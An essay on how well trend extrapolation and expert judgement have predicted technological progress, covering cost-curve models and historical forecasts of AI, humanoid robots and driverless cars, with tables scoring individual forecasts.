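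In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the two laws with four other formulas on 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen past date and checking its forecasts against what happened afterwards. Wright's law predicted best, and Moore's law was close behind, though the gap widened slightly at long horizons. They dropped one formula that combined time and production because it predicted very badly despite fitting past data well, which suggests that it had fitted chance variation in the data.

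The technology being forecast affected the errors about ten times as much as the formula did. Some of the best forecasts were for beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one formula made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction. Switching formulas therefore offers little protection if a trend changes.

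### How uncertain a trend forecast is

A curve drawn into the future is more useful if we know how far off it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for Moore's law in its general form. In their basic model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and K is the standard deviation of the noise. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage of materials pushes the price up one year, the next forecast starts from the higher price and includes no return to the old trend line.

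The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes and extends it for τ years, the forecast horizon. Two things can then go wrong. New shocks will accumulate, and since the squares of independent shocks add up, they contribute K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong. An average of m noisy changes has an expected squared error of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after τ years it contributes K²τ²/m. Together:

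expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15 for solar modules. Suppose we use ten years of data on a product with these values to forecast its cost ten years ahead. The median forecast is e^(−0.10 × 10), or 37 percent of today's cost. The expected squared error is 0.15² × (10 + 100/10) = 0.45, half from future shocks and half from not knowing the drift. Its square root is 0.67, so the one-sigma range runs from e^(−1.67) to e^(−0.33), or about 19 to 72 percent of today's cost, and should contain the true cost about two times in three. The calculation treats K as known, and estimating K from the same ten years adds more uncertainty.

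Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on six years of prices. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because similar shocks tend to occur in consecutive years. After they added one parameter to account for this, the model matched the errors at nearly every horizon. They chose the parameter's value to get that match, so the size of the errors is not an independent test of the model, though a single parameter could easily have failed to fit 20 horizons at once.

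This table extends the illustration to other horizons, as a percentage of today's cost.

| Years ahead | Median forecast | One-sigma range, basic model | One-sigma range, shocks in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 77% to 106% | 77% to 106% |
| 5 | 61% | 40% to 91% | 36% to 103% |
| 10 | 37% | 19% to 72% | 15% to 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 4% to 43% | 3% to 64% |

Their own solar forecast started from $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their parameters imply a median of about $0.30 for 2023, with a one-sigma range of roughly $0.15 to $0.62. Terzi and Nicoli give the actual price as $0.31 in 2023 dollars, or about $0.24 after adjusting for inflation, so solar module prices fell slightly faster than the trend predicted. Across all 53 technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted at horizons beyond 11 years, but few of the price series are long enough to test this.

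These errors look large for a method with a good reputation, partly because chips improve so fast. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have noisier costs, which makes their future prices harder to predict. But it is easier to predict when they will reach a given price. Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, so by the basic formula, a ten-year forecast from ten years of data would typically miss the price by a factor of nearly three. With the price falling by almost 40 percent a year, an error of that size puts the date off by about two years. For the solar panels in the illustration, the typical price error is only a factor of two, but the date is off by nearly seven years.

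This may help explain why computing did so well on Albright's list. Computing costs were falling so steeply that a mistake about the trend shifted the predicted date by only a couple of years. Albright attributed computing's success to costs that were already falling steadily, but the costs of many chemicals were also falling steadily.

Prices also fell steadily in industries that had no equivalent of Moore's law to plan around. Acrylic fibre got about 10 percent cheaper a year and polyvinyl chloride about 7 percent. Planning may have steadied the trend in chips, but these examples suggest that Moore's law was not merely self-fulfilling.

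### Trends against expert judgement

The 2018 study of old forecasts found that trend analysis succeeded far more often than expert opinion, but almost all of its expert forecasts came from one panel. Meng and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, because their experts and trend models forecast the same energy costs. They took expert estimates from structured surveys, made forecasts from earlier data with Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against costs in 2019. The technologies were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

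The models predicted costs better than the experts. The true cost fell between the models' 5th and 95th percentiles much more often than between the experts', and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts were overconfident, and their forecasts for 2030 also generally have narrower ranges than the models'.

But both methods underestimated progress. The median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, probably because new policies and growing markets changed the whole energy sector at once. Those shared changes also make the six cases less independent than they look. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, warns against concluding that models beat experts in most cases. No forecast in the comparison extended more than ten years ahead.

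Later work also finds that many forecasts for batteries and solar power were too pessimistic. The 1,100 expert forecasts in a database about electric trucks suggested that battery packs would cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, battery packs reached that price in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

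Trend models need a series of past costs, which a new technology doesn't have. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes how Sievert and colleagues instead asked experts how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be customized, then looked up how quickly similar technologies had become cheaper. When they tried this on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the predicted ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. Experts seem to judge a technology's characteristics better than its future cost.

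### Where the trends broke

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs through each second, rose exponentially for decades along with the number of transistors, then stalled. Slides on the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) date the end of exponential performance growth to 2004. Transistors kept shrinking, but engineers could no longer lower the voltage to match, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when switched off. Without the lower voltage, faster chips ran hotter. The National Research Council concluded that the extra power had become hard to justify economically, and a phone has to run on a few watts or it gets too hot to hold.

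A graph of clock speeds in 2000 showed no sign of this, but engineers could predict it from the physics. According to Luu, specialists so widely expected the end of Dennard's rule that undergraduate courses covered it. Luu criticizes Kurzweil for looking at the shape of the curve and ignoring the mechanism, which led him to predict that growth would accelerate when engineers expected it to slow. Moore, by contrast, forecast a slowdown in 1975 because he knew which source of growth was running out.

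Trends can also stop when no physical limit is near. The cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 by the early 1970s. At that rate, it would have reached about $2,000 by the early 1990s. Instead, it rose slightly after the Apollo programme ended and its Saturn V rocket was retired, then barely moved until the 1990s. Even in 2025, the cost was nearly twice what the trend had predicted for the early 1990s. Terzi and Nicoli found that costs fell by only about 6 percent per doubling within a family of rockets, against 21 percent overall. Much of the long-run trend came from switching to cheaper rockets, and so depended on people deciding to build them.

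Technologies often follow an S-curve, in which growth is nearly exponential at first and then levels off. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021) notes that even the history of transistors is compatible with such curves. The early part of an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential, so past data alone may not show how much growth is left.

Some forecasts that look like trend forecasts aren't based on real measurements. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within a decade it would add more than a year every year. Luu checked the first number and found that the yearly gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. A plot of the actual figures would have shown a roughly straight or flattening line.

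### From computing power to a machine that uses it

Many forecasts go beyond extending a trend, such as falling chip prices, and predict a machine that people will build from the chips. Moore's 1965 remark that an electronic wristwatch "needs only a display to be feasible today" shows why this is difficult. Chips were already good enough, so extending the chip trend could not predict when the watch would arrive. That depended on displays, and digital watches went on sale in 1972.

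A machine can't be built until all of its parts exist, so the date it arrives depends on whichever part comes last. The chip trend gives a useful date only if that part is computing power. Otherwise, cheaper chips don't make the machine possible until the missing part exists.

The missing part may not be a technology. France began giving telephone subscribers free terminals in 1981, and by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up numbers, buy train tickets and meet strangers. That year, about 40 American online services had 750,000 customers between them, and the publisher of a trade newsletter called the business "languishing". According to IEEE Spectrum, high costs and awkward technology held the American services back until the World Wide Web arrived. Both countries could buy the same generation of chips, so a forecast based on chips would have predicted that online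 services would catch on in both at the same time.

Even when a technology lacks only computing power, forecasters have to know how much it needs. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and two experts disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how much a household robot needs. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so their predicted dates will be about 20 years apart even though they agree about the trend. The same problem arises when people extend a trend in AI test results to predict when AI will do a job.

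Forecasts of microscopic machines went even further beyond the chip trend. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" generalizes from trends such as Moore's law, and he expected it to lead within a few decades to feats of nanoengineering, including robots small enough to travel through the bloodstream. IEEE Spectrum reports that he dismissed objections by appealing to Moore's law. But chip makers had measured the width of lines printed on flat silicon, which fell from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Finer lines make smaller circuits possible, but a robot in the bloodstream also has to carry or collect energy, move, recognize where it is and act without supervision, and the chip trend measured none of these abilities.

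Shrinking a machine makes some engineering problems harder. A battery with half the length, width and height has an eighth of the volume, so it stores about an eighth of the energy. Shrinking transistors according to Dennard's rule improved them in almost every way, but there is no such rule for small machines.

Trends in an input predict a use when people can state what the use requires in the same units as the trend. A memory chip's capacity is closely tied to its number of components, so Moore's curve predicted roughly when each new size of memory would arrive. Farmer and Lafond calculate the probability that solar modules will undercut a competing technology by a given year, which they can do because both have a price. But they warn that modules are only part of the cost of a solar installation, and that the rest has not fallen as fast.

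### Which trends people remember

Testing trend forecasts requires long records, which seldom exist for failed technologies. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten years of unbroken price and production figures for a product that still did the same job at the end. A product that people stopped making after four years couldn't qualify. They used every series that met these conditions rather than selecting successful technologies themselves, but the conditions still favored technologies that succeeded.

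Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period. These included crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive by about 14 percent a year. Removing them suited the purpose of studying technologies that improve, and Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results are not sensitive to which data they leave out. But they chose what to remove using the complete series, including the years that the hindcasts then predicted, so they excluded nuclear power using data that a planner in 1970 would not have had.

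Moore's own 1975 graph also leaves out some chips. It shows none from 1965 to 1968, and the line would have looked much less regular with them included. Moore later explained that it had been hard to find products from those years whose complexity came close to the limit. Leaving out the others was reasonable for a graph of the most complex chips manufacturers could make. But Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without this explanation, and Mollick thinks these articles did much to establish the belief in an unbroken trend.

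Futurists can also declare a trend important just before it ends. Luu found that Alvin Toffler, a best-selling author of the 1970s, had "an incredible knack" for this. The mistake is easy to make because a trend usually has to run for a long time before anyone writes a book about it.

This selection makes the usual comparison with robot forecasts unfair. Tests of trends mostly cover technologies that lasted long enough to leave data, while the old lists of robot forecasts include whatever the panel expected, whether or not anyone built it. The 2018 study avoids much of this bias because its analysts took both kinds of forecast from old documents in their original form, and trend analysis still did much better.

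## Dated forecasts of robots and thinking machines

The claim that autonomous machines always arrive later than forecast usually rests on a few famous quotations. People remember these forecasts because they failed, so they may not be typical, and some mean something different in their original context.

### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often date the forecast to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources, dates it to 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980.

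Simon was discussing which jobs people would keep. He thought their comparative advantage would be greatest in "flexible manipulation of those parts of the environment that are relatively rough", and in some problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. But comparative advantage only determines who does which job most economically, so people could keep the rough manual work even if machines were able to do it. Simon's technical forecast therefore still counts as a failure, although he already expected machines to have the smallest advantage in what we would now call open environments.

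In a 1958 paper with Allen Newell, Simon had also forecast that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years (cited in the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*). In 1968 the best programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks failed AI predictions. No computer beat the world champion until Deep Blue did in 1997. Chess is about as closed as an environment gets, because the rules define every legal move and the program doesn't have to see or move physical pieces. Open environments therefore can't be the only reason people overestimated what machines would do.

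The most extreme quotation comes from a 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. The journalist, Brad Darrach, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". The quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed. He denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, and another researcher complained that Darrach had invented many quotations. The article also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

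Minsky was too optimistic even if we set aside the disputed quotation. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, or by about 1997 if a generation is 30 years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine clever enough to set off an explosion in science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

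### A third of the army's combat vehicles

In 2000 the US Congress made it a goal that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". This appears in *Public Law 106–398*, which contains the defence authorization act for fiscal 2001. The goal did not require autonomy, since remote-controlled vehicles would count. It covered only vehicles bought through the Future Combat System, a programme to re-equip the Army.

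The Army never built the fleet that Congress had in mind. The defence secretary restructured the programme in 2009 and cancelled its manned vehicle (Feickert 2013, *The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV) Program*). The Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, also called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult (Defense Daily, *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*).

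The goal was political, and Congress may have set it high to make the Army move faster. As early as 2002, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that it was unclear whether unmanned ground vehicles would be ready in time for the programme.

The outcome looks better if we count all robots instead of only combat vehicles. By 2014 the United States was deploying over 12,000 ground robots, according to the think tank CNAS (2014). But Freedberg (2017), in *Armed Robots*, found that the ones in development were mostly small and unarmed, and that nearly all of the Army's purchases that year were for clearing mines and roadside bombs. The Army's robotic combat vehicles were still prototypes in January 2025, and the Army planned to equip the first unit with them in fiscal 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle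 (RCV) Program* (2025). After a test of off-road driving software, one official said that the industry was "nowhere near where people think", and another said that soldiers often had to step in.

A single experimental vehicle could meet the standard Kott and Perconti applied to unmanned guns and scouts. Congress's standard, a third of a fleet, was much stricter.

### Where autonomy did arrive

Machines have worked on their own for decades in places that people set up for them. The first industrial robot started work at a General Motors plant in 1961, three years before the RAND panel forecast robots for housework. A conventional factory robot repeats a programmed movement. Conveyors and clamps put each part in the same position, and a fence keeps people out of reach.

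Humanoid robots can be very durable. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built them since 1992, used to run a company that sold factories thousands of robots with a humanlike upper body. One of them, in Oregon, had run for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break, when it went out of use in late 2025 (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

Warehouse robots have more freedom to move, but the warehouse still simplifies their job. Brooks's current company makes robots that carry loads where the warehouse's computer system sends them. They avoid people and vehicles, and a worker can steer one elsewhere by its handle. Brooks says in a later review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, that they work all over North America without remote operators. He has a commercial interest in the comparison with humanoids, but the example shows that a machine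 can work among people with considerable autonomy if its job is narrow enough.

Aircraft autopilots hold the course and height the pilot chooses. Air traffic controllers keep other planes away, and the pilot stays on board to take over. The National Academies called the air "a relatively simple operational environment", but rudimentary unmanned aircraft still took more than 40 years to develop.

Driverless trucks began hauling ore in Western Australia in 2008. The mining company controls the roads, maps them and keeps the public off them. It also fits other vehicles with equipment that reports their positions, so the trucks don't have to detect everything with their own sensors.

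In all these cases, people removed many of the situations that the machine would have handled badly. That helps explain why autonomy arrived first in closed settings, but it doesn't show that forecasts about those settings were more accurate. To find out, we would need dated forecasts of mine trucks and warehouse robots, including forecasts that turned out wrong.

These successes are also easy to overlook. Weber (2021) observes in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* that machines took over most tasks long ago and that we hardly notice them. Lists of famous robot forecasts therefore tend to leave out machines that people now take for granted.

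### Robots for the home

The AI pioneer John McCarthy reportedly said in 1978 that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away". He was honest about his uncertainty, but the forecast could be proved wrong only if domestic robots arrived before 1983 or had still not arrived by 2478.

The robot vacuum cleaner is the home robot that did arrive. A company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. They do one chore and can't climb stairs.

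In January 2018 Brooks forecast that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and sold as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In mid-2026 he reported that there had been no such demonstration. He had also forecast that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, or carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. He is now confident that both of these forecasts will prove correct.

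Brooks scores his own forecasts, as Kurzweil did, and a "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right because it comes true even if the event never happens. But Brooks admits that he expected more progress than there has been. Many people considered him a pessimist in 2018, yet he now thinks he was too optimistic about home robots.

### Humanoid robots

Companies that make humanoid robots have promised much more. Brooks cites a chief executive who said that humanoids would be in 10 percent of American households by 2030, or roughly 13 million homes. Manufacturers worldwide shipped just over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

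Brooks listed twelve objections to such promises in January 2026. Robots that handled objects in front of a live audience had a remote operator, and companies planned to use remote operators in customers' homes too. Batteries lasted minutes, and a robot that fell needed a person to get it back up. Walking robots were unsafe to stand near. An industrial robot has an emergency button that cuts the power, but a humanoid that loses power while balancing may fall on someone. Lighter robots are less dangerous, but they can't support an elderly person who needs help standing.

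His main forecast was that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He thinks companies are collecting the wrong training data, because their methods largely ignore the forces between a hand and an object. But he gives no threshold for "pathetic" and says that dexterity may improve markedly by then, so two fair judges could easily disagree in 2036 about whether he was right.

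Some developers agree with Brooks about today's humanoid robots. He quotes a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said the company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, said humanoids were the right idea but the technology wasn't good enough yet. Neither statement supports Brooks's forecast that robot hands will still be poor in ten years.

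The best evidence against Brooks's scepticism came in September 2026, when the robot maker Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. The robots completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour (Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). This answers the complaint that humanoids only perform in places where they have practised. However, a robot with a 56 percent chance of completing each chore would complete three in a row only about 18 percent of the time, if the chores are independent.

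Tesla's forecasts for its Optimus humanoid robots have slipped. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, forecast that it would build 10,000 that year. A year later he admitted that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to the columnist 尝鲜派 (2026), in *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？*. Tesla announced in October 2026 that production had started but did not disclose how many robots it had built (易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Musk then expected the first deliveries to customers in late 2027 and named hands, durability and AI as the remaining problems (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). In December he still expected useful robots at scale in the last quarter of 2027 but gave no number (Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

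Estimates of how many humanoids do paid work vary widely. The founder of one robotics company estimated that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working and most of the rest had been bought for entertainment (Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026)). *The Jobs Humanoid Robots Are Actually Taking in 2026* (Hale, 2026) uses a stricter count and finds only about 200 in paid jobs, mostly moving plastic crates and loading parts.

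Judging by revenue, humanoid robots seem to do little industrial work so far. Agility, which has sold humanoids for longer than any other company, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its flagship customer. But the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)).

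Humanoid shipments rose 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and extending that trend would give a forecast of how many humanoids people will buy. But theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth, so the trend is little help in predicting when a humanoid will be able to do a warehouse worker's job.

### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Sceptics have made mistakes too. Mortimer Taube, a librarian who wrote an early critique of AI in 1961, argued that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have any. Automatic translation has since become an everyday tool. Taube also seemed to argue that machines couldn't learn, though he admitted that some programs had already learned to play games such as checkers.

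Muehlhauser finds the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of the AI methods of the time largely correct, and impressive in hindsight. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Readers who took him literally would have underestimated what later programs could do on the same kind of machine.

Optimists and sceptics both wrongly assumed that mastering chess required something like general intelligence. Many early researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the essence of human thought. Douglas Hofstadter, a sceptic, speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that only a generally intelligent program would be able to beat everyone. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of moves and couldn't do anything else. After its victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The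 New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players 19 years later.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Forecast date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | 1997, 29 years late |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
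| Good, 1962 | A machine sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970 (he denied it) | A machine has average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | Only a generally intelligent program can beat everyone at chess | None | Wrong by 1997 |
| Hut, 1997 | A computer beats people at Go | About 2097 or later | 2016, at least 80 years early |
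| US Congress, 2000 (a goal) | A third of certain ground combat vehicles are unmanned | 2015 | Missed |
| Brooks, 2018 | No laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any home | Before 2026 | Correct, by his own scoring |
| Musk, 2025 | Tesla builds 10,000 humanoids | 2025 | None doing useful factory work by January 2026 |
| Chief executive cited by Brooks | Humanoids in 10 percent of US homes | 2030 | Open |

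### Were typical forecasters too optimistic?

Most of the forecasts in this table were too optimistic, but the table consists of well-known examples. For human-level AI, we can compare them with what less famous researchers expected. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of these, 27 percent answered 20 years or less, 32 percent chose between 20 and 50 years, and 42 percent chose more than 50 years, meaning after 2022. About three quarters were therefore more cautious than Simon had been in 1960.

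The hype also recurred less often than people suggest. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as likely to arrive soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. By 1986, one of these systems was saving a computer maker an estimated $40 million a year.

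The largest check on the famous examples is a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Thirty-four of these dates (36 percent) were 16 to 25 years after the forecast, which gives some support to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the theory that forecasters expect AI just before they die, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

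Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. Both comparisons were flawed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so an AI researcher who gave reasons could be counted as a non-expert. Brooks and Kurzweil were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake. When Armstrong regrouped the forecasters, 54 percent of predictions by researchers working specifically on general AI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers.

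A different problem with the comparison to past failures is that a list of failures contains too many short forecasts, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. If one person in 1990 forecast AI in 10 years and another forecast it in 40, only the first forecast had failed by 2012, even if both people were equally bad at forecasting. We therefore can't conclude that new forecasts will fail just because they look similar to past failures.

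AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, later removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions (AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). The six from before 1980 all expected AI in less than the set's median of 30 years. This would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time, so the early predictions were probably unusually optimistic. But surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them.

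Even the cleaned database is not a representative sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of its predictions came from the first AI scientists, from a close circle of 1990s futurists, and from people interviewed by a single blogger. We also can't yet use it to judge whether recent forecasters were too optimistic, because the median predicted date is 2030 by Armstrong and Sotala's method.

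Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for why AI's arrival is hard to predict doesn't depend on the flawed comparisons. They distinguish progress that needs a lot of work from progress that needs a new idea. Moore's law is predictable because it averages the work of many engineers, but nobody can predict when an insight will come. They observed that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Muehlhauser found only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three extended the trend in computing power until it matched an estimate for the brain. Such a forecast assumes that no new idea is needed, or that it will arrive by the time the hardware does.

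The best-known early forecasters of human-level AI were more optimistic than their colleagues. For household robots, the optimism was more widespread. The median date from Gordon and Helmer's panel was about 1990, so the typical respondent was at least 36 years too early.

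## Driverless cars: the forecasts, the delay and the service that arrived

Gordon and Helmer's panel was also too early about self-driving cars, which it expected by about 2010. The public couldn't hail a driverless taxi until October 2020, but by late 2026 they were running in more than a dozen American cities. Few autonomous machines are so well documented. Executives promised them by particular dates, regulators count the rides, and Brooks has scored his own forecasts about driverless cars every year since 2018.

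### Three races and an early sceptic

In March 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little more than seven miles.

DARPA held the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles of desert. This time five of the 23 vehicles finished. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours, and all but one of the entrants got farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

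The jump from 7 miles to 132 in nineteen months is weak evidence about progress in city driving. DARPA had closed the route to traffic, and two hours before the start it gave each team a file of nearly 3,000 GPS points marking it. The vehicles mainly had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles.

The third race, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a closed air force base in California. The cars had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours and obey traffic law while sharing the road with each other and with cars driven by professionals. Six of the 11 finalists finished. Carnegie Mellon's car won in a little over four hours, averaging about 14 miles an hour. The course imitated an open environment but was still a closed one, with no pedestrians or traffic lights.

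Some experts had expected much less. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of work that would be hard to automate. They argued that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic takes in so much information that it was hard to imagine finding rules to replace the driver's judgement. Three years later, driverless cars were making such turns on the closed base. In 2010 Google said its cars had driven 140,000 miles, mostly on public roads, with a person ready to take over.

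Levy and Murnane gave no date, so we can't say how many years off they were. They were right that nobody could write down all the rules of driving, but engineers overcame this partly by training software on examples, which Levy and Murnane had not allowed for.

### What companies promised

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 with engineers from the winning Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars at Google, co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the cars within five years. Chris Urmson, who led the project, told a TED audience in March 2015 that his elder son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure he didn't get one.

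In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have driverless cars without steering wheels or pedals in high-volume commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. He also expected private car ownership to all but end in major US cities by 2025.

Musk promised the most. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million "robotaxis" on the road the following year. Most were to be cars that customers already owned or would soon buy, made driverless by a software update.

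Google's project had by then become Waymo, a separate company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In March 2018 Waymo said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars to its fleet in their first two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day. It expected the Jaguars to join its service in 2020, so the forecast was for about 2022.

Brooks shows a chart of twenty such forecasts by senior executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some of them by 2018, and in his judgement none of those eighteen had come true.

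### How late the driverless car was

It is fair to say that none of the promises came true if each had to be met in full. Ford never launched its car, and in 2022 it closed the developer it had backed to build the driving software. Lyft still relied on human drivers for most of its rides. But the date when the technology arrived, from any company, depends on what counts as arrival.

The loosest of three reasonable standards is a ride that any member of the public can take with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo offered this in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. The second is a service in several cities. Brooks counts five for Waymo in 2025, after it added Austin and Atlanta to Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The third is a car that a person can own and that drives itself anywhere. Nobody could buy one in 2026. The table gives the delay in calendar years.

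| Promise | Due | First public ride, 2020 | Five US cities, 2025 | Private car that drives anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND panel, 1964 | 1990 to 2010 | 10 to 30 years late | 15 to 35 years late | At least 16 to 36 years late |
| Brin, 2012 | 2017 | 3 years late | 8 years late | At least 9 years late |
| Urmson, 2015 | 2019 | 1 year late | 6 years late | At least 7 years late |
| Ford, 2016 | 2021 | 1 year early | 4 years late | At least 5 years late |
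| Lyft, 2016 | 2021 | 1 year early | 4 years late | At least 5 years late |
| Musk, 2019 | 2020 | On time | 5 years late | At least 6 years late |

The five promises from 2012 onwards were less than half a year late on average if a first public ride was enough, but more than five years late if the forecast required service in five cities. Within Mullins's 30 percent margin, four of the five would count as timely successes by the first standard and none by the second. A standard as loose as the first may explain the robotics result of Fye and colleagues.

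Even the first standard is open to interpretation, because Brin said only that ordinary people would "experience" self-driving cars. Waymo began giving rides to selected families in Phoenix in April 2017, within the five years, but with an employee behind the wheel. If those rides don't count, the forecast came true three years late.

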